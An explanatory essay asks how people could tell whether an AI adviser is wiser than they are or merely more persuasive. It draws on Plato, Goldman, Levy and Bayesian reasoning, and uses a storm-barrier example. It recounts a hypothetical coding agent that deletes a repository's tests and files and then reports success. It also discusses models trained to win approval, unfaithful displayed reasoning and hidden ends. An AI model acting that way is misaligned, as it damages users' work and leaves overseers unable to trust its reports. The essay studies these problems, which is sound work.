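# How humans could verify that an AI is wiser than they are, and not merely more persuasive

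## What wisdom is and what verifying it would mean

People ask AI systems for advice about illness, money, law and government, and some researchers hope that such systems will one day judge these matters better than any person can. It would be hard to tell whether that had happened, because the people judging the system would understand these matters less well than it did, and a system that was only persuasive would make much the same impression on them.

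Suppose a government plans a storm barrier across an estuary. Its hydrologists, engineers and economists all favour the plan. The government also consults an AI system, which advises against the barrier and recommends spending the money on moving three low-lying towns inland. The ministers question the system for an afternoon. It answers every objection, nobody in the room can find a fault in the answers, and the cabinet cancels the barrier.

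By evening the ministers know only that the arguments convinced them. They could have been equally convinced by a system that understood estuaries no better than the hydrologists do but knew much better how to persuade ministers. The experts' dissent is some evidence against the system, but it isn't conclusive, because a wiser adviser would also sometimes contradict the experts. Waiting may not settle the question either, because if the government never builds the barrier, nobody will see how well it would have held.

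The case is imaginary, though people have proposed something close to it. Ashwin Acharya and Michaelah Gertz-Billingsley, whose essay appears in AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, want the institutions that advise governments to start building systems that answer both the questions officials ask and the ones they should have asked. Such systems might mostly summarise human experts at first, but later, on some topics, they might produce most of the expert discussion themselves.

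### The terms

The adviser in the example would probably be a language model. Such a model takes in a text, generates the next word or piece of a word, adds it to the text, and runs again on the longer text (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, *Imagining and building wise machines*, 2026). It writes everything this way, including an argument about sea walls.

A model trained only to continue text is not yet a good adviser, so developers also train it on human ratings. Usually, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer people will prefer, and the developers adjust the language model until its answers score well with the second model. This process therefore trains the language model to win approval. Raters often prefer correct answers, but when they prefer a false answer to a true one, the training rewards the false one.

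The cabinet is the *evaluator*, meaning the person or group that judges the system and is less capable than it on the question at hand. *Persuasiveness* is the power to change what the evaluator believes or does, whether or not the change brings the evaluator closer to the truth. *Verification* means gathering evidence that would be different if the system were merely persuasive. The afternoon of questions produced very little such evidence. It could have exposed a clumsy system, but a wise system and a merely persuasive one would both have passed.

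*Deference* means adopting or acting on another's judgement because it is theirs, even where one's own reasoning leads to a different conclusion. A minister who stopped understanding the argument at the hydraulic model and voted with the system anyway is deferring, while one who followed the argument about silt and sea level and now agrees with it is not. Most advice-taking mixes deference with agreement, which matters for verification because people are poor at noticing where they stopped following the argument and began trusting the adviser.

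### Four accounts of wisdom

What a test for wisdom should measure depends on what wisdom is, and people who write about wise AI mean rather different things by the word.

The definition with the most practical flavour comes from Cotton-Barratt, in *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, the announcement of a contest that he organised in 2024 with the research group AI Impacts. Wisdom there is "thinking/planning which is good at avoiding large-scale errors". His picture of something smart but unwise is a plan in which each clever step follows well from the one before, while the plan as a whole has lost sight of its purpose and ends up working against it. He adds a subtler skill, that of noticing when an old way of carving up a problem has smuggled in a bad assumption. (Perhaps the estuary experts have all been asking how to keep the water out, and never whether the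 towns should stay.)

To test for this, an evaluator would have to count the large errors a system avoided, which is hard. Large errors are rare, so a short record provides little evidence, and an avoided disaster looks the same as one that was never going to happen. A system that advised against every ambitious project would also have a perfect record of no collapsed barriers, even in places where failing to build one was the large error. The definition also depends on a prior view of what counts as an error. *Designing Artificial Wisdom*, another of the prize-winning entries, by Jordan Arel, offers "having good terminal goals and sub-goals" as an alternative definition, where terminal goals are those pursued for their own sake. This makes the judgment about goals explicit, but it is even harder to measure.

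Oscar Delaney's entry in the same contest, *Tentatively against making AIs ‘wise’* (2024), criticises the contest's definition of wisdom as too close to plain good thinking, since it makes him think of generals and logistics planners. He proposes "the ability to intuitively form good views about important topics" instead. On this account, a wise person has seen so many related situations that they can judge a new one quickly, without much deliberate reasoning. Rudolf Laine, who won the contest's top prize, has a similar but more technical idea. According to AI Impacts' summary, he distinguishes direct optimisation, which solves a problem by searching through alternatives on the spot, from amortised optimisation, which solves it by applying past data and computation. He argues that much of wisdom depends on the amortised kind.

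An intuition has no steps to inspect, so a test of wisdom in this sense can only look at results. It would need many judgements on questions whose answers become known, and some reason to think those questions resemble the important ones whose answers don't. The philosopher David Manley, one of the contest's judges, objected to Laine that past selection can polish something for a purpose unrelated to being right. He points out that many memes succeed because they are good at spreading and do their hosts no good. Training on human ratings also involves selection, in this case for being liked, so a model's polished snap judgements could reflect a great deal of past experience of what people find convincing.

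Johnson and colleagues start instead from the kind of problem that calls for wisdom. They call a problem intractable when analysis can't solve it because the values at stake share no common scale, nobody can list the possible outcomes, the situation lies far outside past experience, or the calculation would take more resources than anyone could have. People handle such problems with what the paper calls object-level strategies, such as rules of thumb, stories about causes, and formal calculation. These strategies can give conflicting advice, as with "look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost," which are both sound. So a wise person also needs metacognition, or thinking that manages other thinking, to seek out missing information, choose between conflicting strategies, and check whether the result makes sense.

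Johnson and colleagues consider the central part of wisdom to be *perspectival metacognition*, which means coordinating several standpoints that can't all be satisfied while keeping track of the limits of one's own knowledge. Their example is Daphne, a world-class cardiologist who consults a junior colleague because he knows the patient's history better. She sees that she is missing something, looks for someone who has it, considers whether his knowledge fits this patient, and then adopts his view, and none of these steps requires brilliance.

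Measuring this in a machine is difficult, according to the paper. Because wisdom lies in how one chooses a strategy, a test must judge the process as well as the outcome, and it must describe each situation in enough detail to resemble real life. Existing tests of machine metacognition mostly compare a model's stated confidence with how often it is right. These tests work well and use mature methods, but they cover only tidy laboratory domains. Tasks borrowed from psychology experiments tend to measure only outcomes, and because the originals appear in the training data, testers would have to change the content of each task while keeping its structure.

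The authors suggest starting from tasks that psychologists use to measure wise reasoning in people. The model would get a new, detailed social dilemma, or a choice between options that can't be compared on a single scale, and reflect on what to do next. Human raters would score the reflection against criteria fixed in advance, and other models could take over the scoring if their scores agreed with the humans'. Some problems should concern the AI's own position, such as whether to carry out an ethically debatable request. The authors write that even these tests can't substitute for contact with the real world, so they want such systems introduced slowly.

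This seems a sensible way to compare today's models, but it doesn't reliably distinguish wisdom from persuasiveness. The paper partly acknowledges the problem when it discusses training, noting that an output may please a human judge for the wrong reasons. Raters who score written reflections for humility and balance are judging only the prose, so a model that has learned what humble, balanced prose looks like will do well whether or not any humility went into producing it. The criteria also come from people, so they can reward a model only for wisdom that the raters can recognise. The paper lists as outstanding questions whether AI wisdom might exceed human wisdom and, if so, how humans would know, but the benchmark proposals don't answer them.

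It is also possible that psychologists' tools measure something other than wisdom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wisdom in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy* (2026), by Shane Ryan and Sharon Ryan, reports Jason Swartwood's argument that wisdom is a normative ideal, a standard for how people ought to decide, and that empirical research alone can't determine what meets it.

Philosophers in that tradition emphasize ends. Most theorists the entry surveys agree that a wise person understands how to live well, and that this includes knowing what is worth wanting. Stephen Grimm, for example, requires knowledge of what is good or important for well-being, of where one stands in relation to it, and of a strategy for reaching it. Aristotle went further, holding that nobody can be practically wise without being good. Dennis Whitcomb disagrees and thinks that a deeply evil person could be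 wise, as could someone too depressed to want a good life, whose advice he says he would still take to heart.

Whitcomb's cases are useful for judging machines. Suppose he is right about the word "wisdom", and an evil sage is possible. Such a sage knows exactly what would be good for the three towns and has no wish to bring it about. An evaluator who had established the sage's knowledge beyond doubt would still have no reason to follow the advice. So whether or not Whitcomb is right about the word, anyone thinking of acting on advice needs evidence about the adviser's ends as well as its knowledge. The definition of wisdom used here, good judgement about what matters and what to do, covers both. A test would have to find out what ends the system pursues, and somebody would then have to judge whether those ends are worth pursuing, which people disagree about even when no machine is involved.

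### Intelligence, knowledge and expertise

Chang (2026) argues in *Architectural Wisdom* that an intelligent agent accepts a goal and works within it, while a wise agent asks whether anyone should pursue the goal at all. Chang is answering the "intelligence-completeness thesis", which holds that wisdom is just a great deal of intelligence, because a truly intelligent agent would look far ahead, consider everyone affected and avoid irreversible losses, since all of these bear on reaching its goals. But a perfect planner told to maximise the production of paperclips would turn everything into paperclips without making a planning error. The example rests on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

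The reply refutes the claim that intelligence guarantees wisdom. It is weaker against a milder claim, which Chang accepts, that smarter systems on average handle long horizons and affected parties better. That may be true, but skill in pursuing an end is no evidence that the end is good, and a cabinet cannot learn a plan's purpose from the plan's quality.

In a more everyday example from Chang, someone tells a coding agent to clean up a software repository. The agent deletes the tests, rewrites the documentation, removes some inconvenient files and reports success. The repository does look cleaner, but the tests were how people found the project's faults, so in deleting them the agent both damaged the project and removed the means of noticing the damage.

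Knowledge falls short of wisdom in a different way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's older entry, *Wisdom*, observes that some of the most knowledgeable people are not wise, because they lack the practical sense of how to get on in all kinds of situations. Learning another fact doesn't generally make someone wiser, either. The 2026 entry gives the example of two people who understand equally well how to live, but only one of them knows how to open an emergency airway in a patient's neck. That knowledge is valuable, but it would be odd to call the person who has it wiser. Similarly, a language model may know more hydrology than the hydrologists, but that alone doesn't make it wiser than they are.

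Expertise is closer, and AlphaGo is a useful example. AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, beat the best human players of the board game Go. As Delaney describes it, a policy network has learned from vast numbers of games which moves look strong, and a search procedure then explores how the game might continue from them. The policy network can list the moves it rates highly but can't explain why they are good. Delaney likens the policy network to wisdom and the plodding search to being smart.

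People can still check AlphaGo's strength, because the rules of Go determine who won independently of anything AlphaGo outputs. One win wouldn't prove that any particular move was good, but a long run of wins against strong opponents shows that AlphaGo's way of choosing moves is good. So people can have grounds to trust a judgement given without reasons, provided that outcomes arrive often and everyone agrees how to score them. The estuary decision will be made only once, its results will take decades to appear, and there is no agreed way to score them. A good part of the ministers' problem is also deciding what is worth pursuing, whereas AlphaGo's goal of winning is fixed.

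Some philosophers hold that wisdom is an expert skill. Swartwood compares it to the decision-making of experienced firefighters, who often know what to do before they can say why. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Matt Stichter, who also defends the skill view, discusses the worry that skills develop through feedback, but it is hard to find out whether one got a moral question right. This problem seems worse for a language model, because the feedback developers can most easily supply on moral questions is whether people liked the answer.

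A sage may be right but unable to say why. Many philosophers hesitate to call such a person fully wise, because across cultures people go to the wise for advice, and good advice usually comes with some explanation. The bigger problem for an evaluator is that without reasons to examine, only the sage's results can be checked. Pressing the sage for reasons may not help. Delaney notes that people can produce justifications for their intuitions after the fact, and that these are often not what led to the judgement. An evaluator impressed by such justifications is responding to the sage's skill with words.

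### Checkable reasoners and inscrutable sages

Delaney uses this contrast to recommend building a "Peter Singer AI", named after the moral philosopher, before a "Dalai Lama AI". The first starts from widely shared moral intuitions and works out what follows in careful steps that anyone can go through. The second is full of wise insights, but it is difficult to follow or verify how it reached them, if it did so systematically at all. Delaney argues that early advanced systems might have better intuitions than people without being so far ahead that anyone should trust them blindly, and that even a vastly superior system might have aims of its own. He would therefore have the machine do the careful reasoning, have people or narrower AI systems check it closely, and leave the overall moral judgement to humans. He allows that people might hand over more once they are very confident in such systems.

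Manley reaches nearly the same conclusion but rejects the vocabulary. He thinks good reasoning that others can follow is crucial to wisdom in any sense worth wanting, and that using an inherited practice most wisely means understanding clearly why one should rely on it. As he uses the word, the Singer machine is the wiser one.

The recommendation's weak point is its assumption that the steps an AI displays are the ones that produced its answer. Delaney stipulates that developers have trained his reasoner to report its internal workings truthfully, but Johnson and colleagues cite recent research in which models asked to reason aloud gave explanations that were not faithful to the underlying process. If so, a tidy chain of reasoning may be just more text that has been good at earning approval. People can still check the steps they are shown, since a valid proof is valid however its author found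 it, and a minister's staff can look up the sediment figures whatever went on inside the model. But a cabinet would want to infer from sound steps that the system reasons well and can be trusted where its steps can't be checked, and unfaithful reasoning undermines that inference.

Others think the world can't wait for the careful version. Chris Leong, another prize-winner, commented under Delaney's essay that his position was the exact opposite. In *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion*, Leong suggests that the leading laboratories may be making a grave mistake by aiming for an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which smarter systems build still smarter ones, and that they should perhaps aim for a wisdom explosion instead. He is most interested in AI advisers, as opposed to agents that act directly in the world, according to his series *Wise AI Wednesdays*.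 Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, expects that trusted advisers would identify threats to human survival, possibly including threats from other AI systems, and would help people coordinate a response. Cotton-Barratt's general reason for hurry is that advanced AI will put people into new, high-stakes situations where experience is a poor guide, and that the ability to automate clever action may get ahead of the ability to automate wise action.

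These are good reasons for wanting wise advisers soon, but they don't show that a given adviser is wise. Goldhaber's hopes rest on advisers with "reliable and shared methods for finding truth", which assumes that somebody has already solved the verification problem. Cotton-Barratt at least lists the problem among the contest's questions, asking what might let people correctly trust wise advice from AI, and tentatively suggests "proofs, audits, track record?" Urgency does affect how much harm waiting for an answer could do, so it matters when deciding whether to defer to an adviser before there is one.

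### A working division

The four accounts overlap, and choosing one would not make the evidence easier to get. It is more useful to split wisdom into parts that require different kinds of evidence.

One part of wisdom is accuracy about the world, including about how high the surges will be in 2060, what the barrier will cost, and how many families will refuse to move. An evaluator can eventually check many of the system's predictions against what happened, but this is a problem for questions that resolve too late or never.

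Another part is judgement of one's own limits, which means the system knows when it doesn't know, asks for the information it lacks, and gives way to someone better placed, as Daphne did. The evidence for this is how closely the system's stated confidence matches how often it is right, and whether it holds back when it should. A modest tone isn't evidence. This part isn't enough for wisdom either, because someone can have it and still not be worth asking for advice. The older Stanford entry describes a hypothetical person who knows very little, all of it trivial, but is perfectly accurate about how little she knows.

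The remaining part of wisdom is soundness of ends. Two systems might agree on the surge heights, the costs and the uncertainty of the forecasts, and still recommend opposite policies because one gives more weight to people who want to die in the town where they were born and the other to people who will live on the estuary in a hundred years. Whether or not floods came would not show which system was right. An evaluator can study what each system favours across many different cases and argue about whether it should, but then the ministers again have to tell a wise argument from a merely persuasive one, as they did that afternoon.

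## Whether the less wise can recognise the wiser

In Plato's *Charmides* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1927), Socrates argues that nobody without medical knowledge can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. If he is right, and wisdom is like medicine in this respect, people less wise than an AI system could question it for years without finding out that it was wiser.

### Socrates and the false doctor

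Socrates' opponent, Critias, has defined the virtue of temperance as a "science of science", meaning knowledge of what is knowledge and what isn't, with no other subject of its own. People who had it would supposedly know what they knew and what they didn't, and could find out the same about others. Socrates says at first that this would be a great benefit. A state run by such people would make no mistakes, because they would hand every task they didn't understand to someone who did. But he doubts that knowledge of knowledge in general could do this work. His argument (170a to 171c) goes roughly like this:

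1. Each branch of knowledge has its own subject, and the subject of medicine is health and disease.
2. So anyone who wants to know whether a man is a doctor must examine him on health and disease, asking whether what he says is true and whether what he does is right.
3. Only someone who knows medicine can settle those two questions.
4. A person who has only the science of science does not know medicine.
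5. So that person cannot tell the doctor from the pretender, and in general experts can recognise only their fellow experts.

Socrates allows that such a person might still see that the doctor knows something, without being able to say what. Even this seems to concede too much, since it is hard to tell that someone has knowledge without recognising that he is right about something in particular.

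The first premise seems to hold for medicine, but less clearly for wisdom. The ministers have spent their lives judging what matters and what to do, sometimes well, so they are more like junior doctors assessing a senior one than like patients. Socrates himself suggests that general knowledge of knowledge might help people examine others on subjects they have also learnt. A moderately wise cabinet could therefore catch many foolish answers. But it would be in the patient's position whenever the system's judgement went beyond its own, and those are the cases in which the system would show that it was wiser.

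The second premise leaves out indirect methods. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gives the example of a juror who did not see a crime and has to choose between two people who say they did. The juror can find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good their eyesight is. Similarly, a patient can ask where a doctor trained and what other doctors think of him, without discussing medicine. This relies on other people having examined the doctor properly, so they face Socrates' problem instead.

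The fourth premise is true by definition of Critias' imaginary expert, but few real evaluators fit that definition, since most people know a little about many subjects. The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Socrates himself says that the examiner considers the doctor's actions as well as his words. Judging whether a treatment was a reasonable choice may take medical knowledge, but anyone can see that a woman who could not walk last month is walking now.

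### When checking is easier than producing

The general objection to Socrates is that checking an answer often takes much less skill than finding it. Most people would need some time to find two whole numbers larger than one that multiply to 8,051, but they can confirm in under a minute that 83 and 97 do.

People with no medical training can often recognise a doctor's expertise in the same way, by its results. As Goldman describes it, a patient is asking which of tens of thousands of medicines will help, and a guess is very unlikely to be right. A single recovery still proves little, because people often get better without treatment. But if one doctor's patients keep recovering, and faster than similar people who go untreated, that is good evidence that the doctor knows something about treating them.

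A spectator who knows only the rules of chess or Go can see who has lost. If every step of a proof is written out, a reader who could not have discovered it can still check it. The philosopher Thomas Grundmann, in an essay also called *Experts*, mentions the Indian mathematician Ramanujan, who grasped correct solutions to hard problems without having proofs. Mathematicians who could never have thought of his formulas later proved many of them, which gave them grounds for taking the rest seriously.

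So Socrates' third premise is false as a general claim. But in each exception, the result arrives while people are still interested, someone without the skill can read it, and an incompetent expert would probably have produced a different one.

Advice about policy often fails on the last two counts. Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, illustrates this with a mechanic. If the new brake pads work, the customer has evidence that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but no evidence that the old ones needed replacing. Much of what people want from a wise adviser is likewise help preventing problems rather than fixing them. If the towns move and no great flood comes, nobody will know whether moving them was a sensible precaution or a waste.

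Levy's other example is the dispute over lockdowns during the COVID pandemic. Lockdowns probably prevented many COVID deaths and probably also did economic and psychological harm, but both effects are hard to measure. Researchers still disagree about the effects of the much earlier recession of 2008. Levy cites one estimate of at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America and another of more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in the OECD countries, but also evidence that total mortality tends to fall in a recession. Deaths are among the easier outcomes to count. A cabinet can't judge specialists by the results of a policy if the specialists can't agree on what those results were.

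Strategy is also hard to judge by results, because there are too few wars for luck to average out. A general can win because the enemy blundered, or lose with the best plan available. Questions of value are harder still to judge, since there may be no later event that would settle them.

### A novice and two experts

Goldman considers a narrower problem than Socrates does. A novice must decide which of two supposed experts to believe when they disagree, and cannot become an expert in the time available. The ministers are in this position if they treat the hydrologists as one expert and the AI system as the other. Scientists can judge a colleague by comparing the colleague's opinions with their own, but a novice has no opinions on the subject worth comparing.

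Goldman argues that a novice who lacks an expert's reasons for a conclusion may still have reasons to think the expert has good ones. He disagrees with another philosopher, John Hardwig, who had concluded that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind.

Goldman calls a statement *esoteric* if only experts are in a position to know whether it is true, and *exoteric* if novices can find out too. Most of the premises in an expert's argument are esoteric, so hearing the argument may not help a novice much. But an esoteric statement can become exoteric. Goldman's example is the claim that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. In 2001 an ordinary person could only guess whether this was true, but on the day anyone outside in Santa Fe will be able to look up and see. If someone's claims of this kind keep turning out true, novices can infer that the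 person has some way of knowing that they lack, even if they never learn what it is. Socrates overlooks this possibility because he has the examiner judge the doctor's words and deeds at the time, when they are still esoteric.

Goldman, writing about human experts, lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use to judge them: the arguments each expert gives, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people who assess experts (including degrees and other credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus surveys how people decide whether to believe more familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new challenge.

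An expert's arguments can help a novice in two ways. Sometimes the novice can check the premises and see that the conclusion follows, which works equally well whether the expert is a human or a machine. More often the novice can only watch how the debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other keeps leaving objections unanswered, Goldman thinks this is some sign that the first knows more, since greater knowledge would best explain the better performance. He says quick, smooth replies are weaker evidence because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them too.

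Grundmann gives very little weight even to how well someone raises and answers objections, since a quack might do this as well as a real expert or better. Levy expects a well-prepared debater to outperform a true expert every time, unless the expert is also a skilled debater. If an AI system argued better than any person, its answers would be only weak evidence of expertise, because skill in argument would explain the perfect answers the ministers heard that afternoon just as well as knowledge of estuaries would.

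### Ten copies and ten experts

Agreement among AI systems seems more promising at first. If the ministers doubt one system, they can ask nine more, and if all ten oppose the barrier, that looks like a consensus.

Goldman shows why it may not be one. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, because they hold the same opinions, yet someone who has already heard the guru learns nothing more from hearing the followers. He proves the point with Bayes' rule, which says how much a piece of evidence should change someone's confidence in a claim. To apply it, one divides the probability of getting the evidence if the claim is true by the probability of getting it if the claim is false, and multiplies the odds of the claim by the result. For two advisers X and Y who both assert a claim H, the multiplier is

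If X and Y both assert a claim H, their combined testimony multiplies the odds that H is true by [P(X asserts H, if H is true) / P(X asserts H, if H is false)] × [P(Y asserts H, if X does and H is true) / P(Y asserts H, if X does and H is false)].

If Y always repeats X, the second bracket is 1 divided by 1, and Y's agreement changes nothing. The same holds if Y agrees with X 80% of the time whether or not X is right. Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

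Suppose the ministers want to know whether the present sea wall will fail by 2040, and start by giving failure a 50% chance. Each adviser has a 70% chance of predicting failure if the wall is going to fail, and a 30% chance if it isn't. One prediction of failure multiplies the odds of failure by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, which should make the ministers 70% confident that the wall will fail. If ten independent experts all predict failure, the odds are multiplied by that ratio ten times, or by about 4,800 in total, and the ministers should be 99.98% confident. If ten identical copies of one AI model all predict failure, the ministers should be only 70% confident, the same as after hearing from one copy.

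Real cases usually lie between these two, but even a small doubt about the advisers' independence can bring the result surprisingly close to that for copies. Suppose the ministers believe that their ten advisers are independent, but allow a 10% chance that all ten are passing on a single opinion. If the wall is going to fail, the chance of hearing ten predictions of failure is 0.1 × 0.7 plus 0.9 × 0.7¹⁰, or about 9.5%. If it isn't, the chance is almost exactly 3%. Hearing all ten predict failure therefore raises the odds of failure by a factor of only 3.2, which leaves the ministers 76% confident that the wall will fail. Ten independent advisers of this quality would hardly ever be unanimous. Even if the wall was going to fail, they would all predict it less than 3% of the time, so their unanimity is a sign that they share a source. The doubt matters less when the advisers are better. If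 each is right 95% of the time, the same 10% doubt still leaves the ministers about 99% confident.

Human experts share sources too. The government's hydrologists may have learnt from the same textbooks, and Goldman thinks such dependence is widespread in any field. But people at least have separate careers, and some build their reputations by proving others wrong. Ten runs of one model share all their training. Their answers may still differ, because the software usually picks each word partly at random. If all ten agree, the ministers can therefore rule out a random slip, but not a mistake the model acquired in training.

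Models from different companies are a harder case. Their developers use similar methods and much of the same text, and people would have to measure how often such models make the same mistakes, because agreement alone doesn't reveal it. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), language models and scientists appraised papers on whether microbes cause cancer, and the models agreed with one another more than the scientists did. The study's explanation is that the scientists wrote concise answers and the models wrote long ones, which gave the models more chances to overlap. Such agreement could also mean that the models were all closer to the truth or that they shared the same habits.

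Goldman says that Y's agreement with X counts if Y reached the conclusion by a separate route, such as a different experiment, or if Y went through X's reasons and looked for objections X had never considered. A second model could do either. The ministers would need some evidence that it catches errors the first model misses, which they could get by planting errors and seeing which ones each model finds. Disagreement is easier to interpret, because if two models give opposite answers about the wall, at least one of them is wrong and the ministers know to look further.

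### Credentials, interests and records

In Goldman's account, credentials are a kind of agreement, because examiners pass students who have mastered the methods and facts the examiners consider basic. An AI system can pass examinations too, and a high mark shows that it knows much of what the examiners know. The mark can't show that the system knows better than they do, because they will mark it down wherever it is right and they are wrong. A medical board knows more than the students it examines, but no human board would have that advantage over a system wiser than all people. People could ask another AI system to certify the first, but they would then need a reason to trust that one.

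Goldman allows certification to spread from experts who have proved themselves in some other way. If novices have verified that a few doctors can cure people, they can reasonably trust the doctors those few have trained or recommended. An AI system with a proven record might certify another in the same way. The reliability of that certification would depend on how the first system got its record, and on whether it was as good at judging other systems as it was at the tasks in the record.

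Interests are often the easiest thing for a novice to discover about a human expert. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Someone who knew no oncology could use those figures. With an AI system, the ministers can ask who built it and whether the builder would profit if the towns moved inland, and they can note that its training rewarded answers that people liked. But the system may have ends of its own, or something that works like ends, and no register of interests lists them.

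Goldman's rule also works best when one expert is biased and the rival isn't. A bias that affects a whole field is much harder for outsiders to detect, and if developers train all the leading systems in similar ways, comparing the systems won't expose a bias they share. Finding no bias is also weak evidence of expertise because, as Grundmann points out, someone can be honest and impartial without being an expert.

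The remaining kind of evidence is the track record, which Goldman thinks may be the novice's best. It applies to machines better than the other kinds do, because whether a predicted eclipse occurs over Santa Fe doesn't depend on who predicted it or how well they argued for it. But even a fairly scored record may not show expertise. Grundmann gives the example of Max, who has an excellent record of answering mathematical questions but knows no advanced mathematics. He gets every answer from his friend Andrew, a world-famous mathematician.

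A language model that had learned to repeat the consensus of hydrologists would have a record like Max's. It would usually be right as long as the hydrologists were, but its record would give no reason to prefer it to them. To show that a system is wiser than the experts, evaluators need cases in which it disagreed with them and later turned out to be right, and enough of these to rule out luck. Such cases will be much rarer than correct answers, and a system only slightly better than the experts might take years to accumulate them.

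### Whether novices can use the criteria at all

Levy accepts Goldman's five criteria and says that people already use them, but argues that they fail in the disputes where people need them. When a dispute lasts, both sides usually have fluent speakers, well-qualified allies and a story about the other side's motives, and a novice would need expert knowledge to tell which of them to trust.

Climate science is his main example. Novices can easily learn that climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that human activity is warming the planet. Contrarians reply that this is groupthink, and by Goldman's own reasoning it matters whether the scientists reached their views independently. But all scientists depend on one another. A biologist accepts the theory of evolution partly on trust, and members of a laboratory often can't repeat each other's work. The healthy amount of dependence varies by field,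 and an outsider doesn't know how much is normal in glaciology. Credentials don't reliably show an outsider whom to trust either, since the campaign to cast doubt on the science included Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences.

Philosophers call it *epistemic trespassing* when an expert judges questions in another field, and they regard the results as unreliable. Levy argues that a novice who judges between experts does much the same with even less preparation. In his view, people use the criteria only to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts universities will trust a professor, and someone who trusts a contrarian institute will trust its prize-winners, though both may apply the criteria with equal care. He would rather change people's surroundings so that reliable sources are easier to recognise, as trade associations and stock exchanges once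 helped strangers do business.

The objection applies with some force to AI systems. Levy worries about sophisticated imitators of expertise, and a merely persuasive AI system could do this better than any lobbyist. A cabinet that asked its usual AI system to vet a new one would also be extending trust in Levy's sense, and its new choice would be no safer than its original one.

The best reply to Levy is Goldman's example of the eclipse, published more than twenty years earlier. A novice can see that a forecast came true while trusting little more than the record of what the forecaster said. Levy grants that some track records are this clear, but answers that disputes with clear records end early, so in the disputes that remain, even the successes are contested. This seems right about old controversies but is less convincing about a new adviser, whose record nobody has examined yet. Levy's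 novices have only the evidence the two sides have left behind, whereas people testing an AI system can choose the questions, write down in advance what would count as a correct answer, and wait for the results.

Grundmann thinks track records are of limited use, because experts in fields such as history, politics and philosophy generally don't make checkable predictions. He argues that laypeople should start by trusting science as an institution, so long as it trains its members, rewards criticism and lets them compete openly. They should then accept what most scientists agree on, and withdraw their trust if they learn that these conditions have broken down, as they did in the Soviet Union when Lysenko's doctrines dominated biology.

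Under Grundmann's rule, the ministers in the estuary case would side with the hydrologists against the AI system. That is probably good advice when the system has little or no track record. But a system wiser than the scientists would look mistaken under this rule until they came to agree with it, so the ministers could not use the rule to learn that the system was wiser while they still needed to know.

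Socrates' argument still shows that a novice's evidence of expertise is limited in scope. Over time, the ministers can establish that a system forecasts surges better than their hydrologists do, because anyone can check the forecasts against a tide gauge. That would give them good reason to believe its next surge forecast, but much less reason to accept its view that the towns should move, which depends partly on surges and partly on judgements that can't be checked against a tide gauge.

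## What being persuaded is evidence of

Much of the ministers' evidence about whether the towns should move is their own conviction. They doubted the system's advice at noon and believed it by evening. The more often an afternoon like that would have persuaded them of bad advice, the weaker their change of mind is as evidence that this advice is good.

### The ratio

Bayes' rule, which gave the weight of ten agreeing advisers, also gives the weight of being convinced:

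odds that the claim is true, once convinced = odds beforehand × P(convinced, if the claim is true) / P(convinced, if the claim is false)

Suppose the ministers, with all their experts against the idea, initially gave a 20% chance that moving the towns was the better plan, which is odds of 1 to 4. If the adviser would convince them 60% of the time when right and 30% of the time when wrong, the ratio of those chances is 2. Being convinced should then double their odds to 1 to 2, or about 33%. If the adviser could convince them of anything, the ratio is 1 and they should stay at 20%, however sure they feel, because being convinced is evidence only of the adviser's persuasiveness.

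Getting better at persuasion can make an adviser's successes less informative. Suppose the first adviser becomes charming enough to win over half of the people who would otherwise have held out, whether its claim is true or false. It now convinces people 80% of the time when right and 65% when wrong. The ratio has dropped from 2 to 1.2, so ministers who are convinced should be only 24% confident that the claim is true. A failure to convince them is as informative as before, but happens half as often. By contrast, an adviser who learnt to explain true claims more clearly, but got no better at arguing for false ones, might go from 60% to 90% on the true ones and raise the ratio to 3.

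People who understand an argument can judge it by its steps, without treating their own conviction as evidence, but only for the steps they have really checked. A reader who has gone through a short proof line by line would hardly ever end up convinced if the theorem were false, so their conviction is strong evidence that it is true. Where the ministers found the system's answers plausible and moved on, they have only their conviction to go by.

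The formula also leaves out how the adviser came to argue for this claim. An honest and knowledgeable adviser mostly argues for true claims, so its recommendation to move the towns is evidence even before it gives reasons. The full calculation therefore has two ratios, one for the adviser's choice of claim and one for its success in convincing people of it. A known track record helps estimate the first, while the afternoon of questions mainly helps estimate the second, which experimenters can measure by assigning an adviser a side.

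They usually report the result as a *truth advantage*, meaning how much more often an arguer convinces people when the claim is true than when it is false. But the same gap in percentage points can correspond to different ratios between the two rates. Success rates of 95% for true claims and 80% for false ones differ by 15 points and have a ratio of about 1.2, while rates of 20% and 5% also differ by 15 points but have a ratio of 4.

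### Advisers with good and bad records

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how people respond to an adviser over several conversations. People first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a language model. The experimenters told the adviser which answer to defend. On the first four questions, the adviser defended the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the person, and the experimenters recorded whether the person switched answers.

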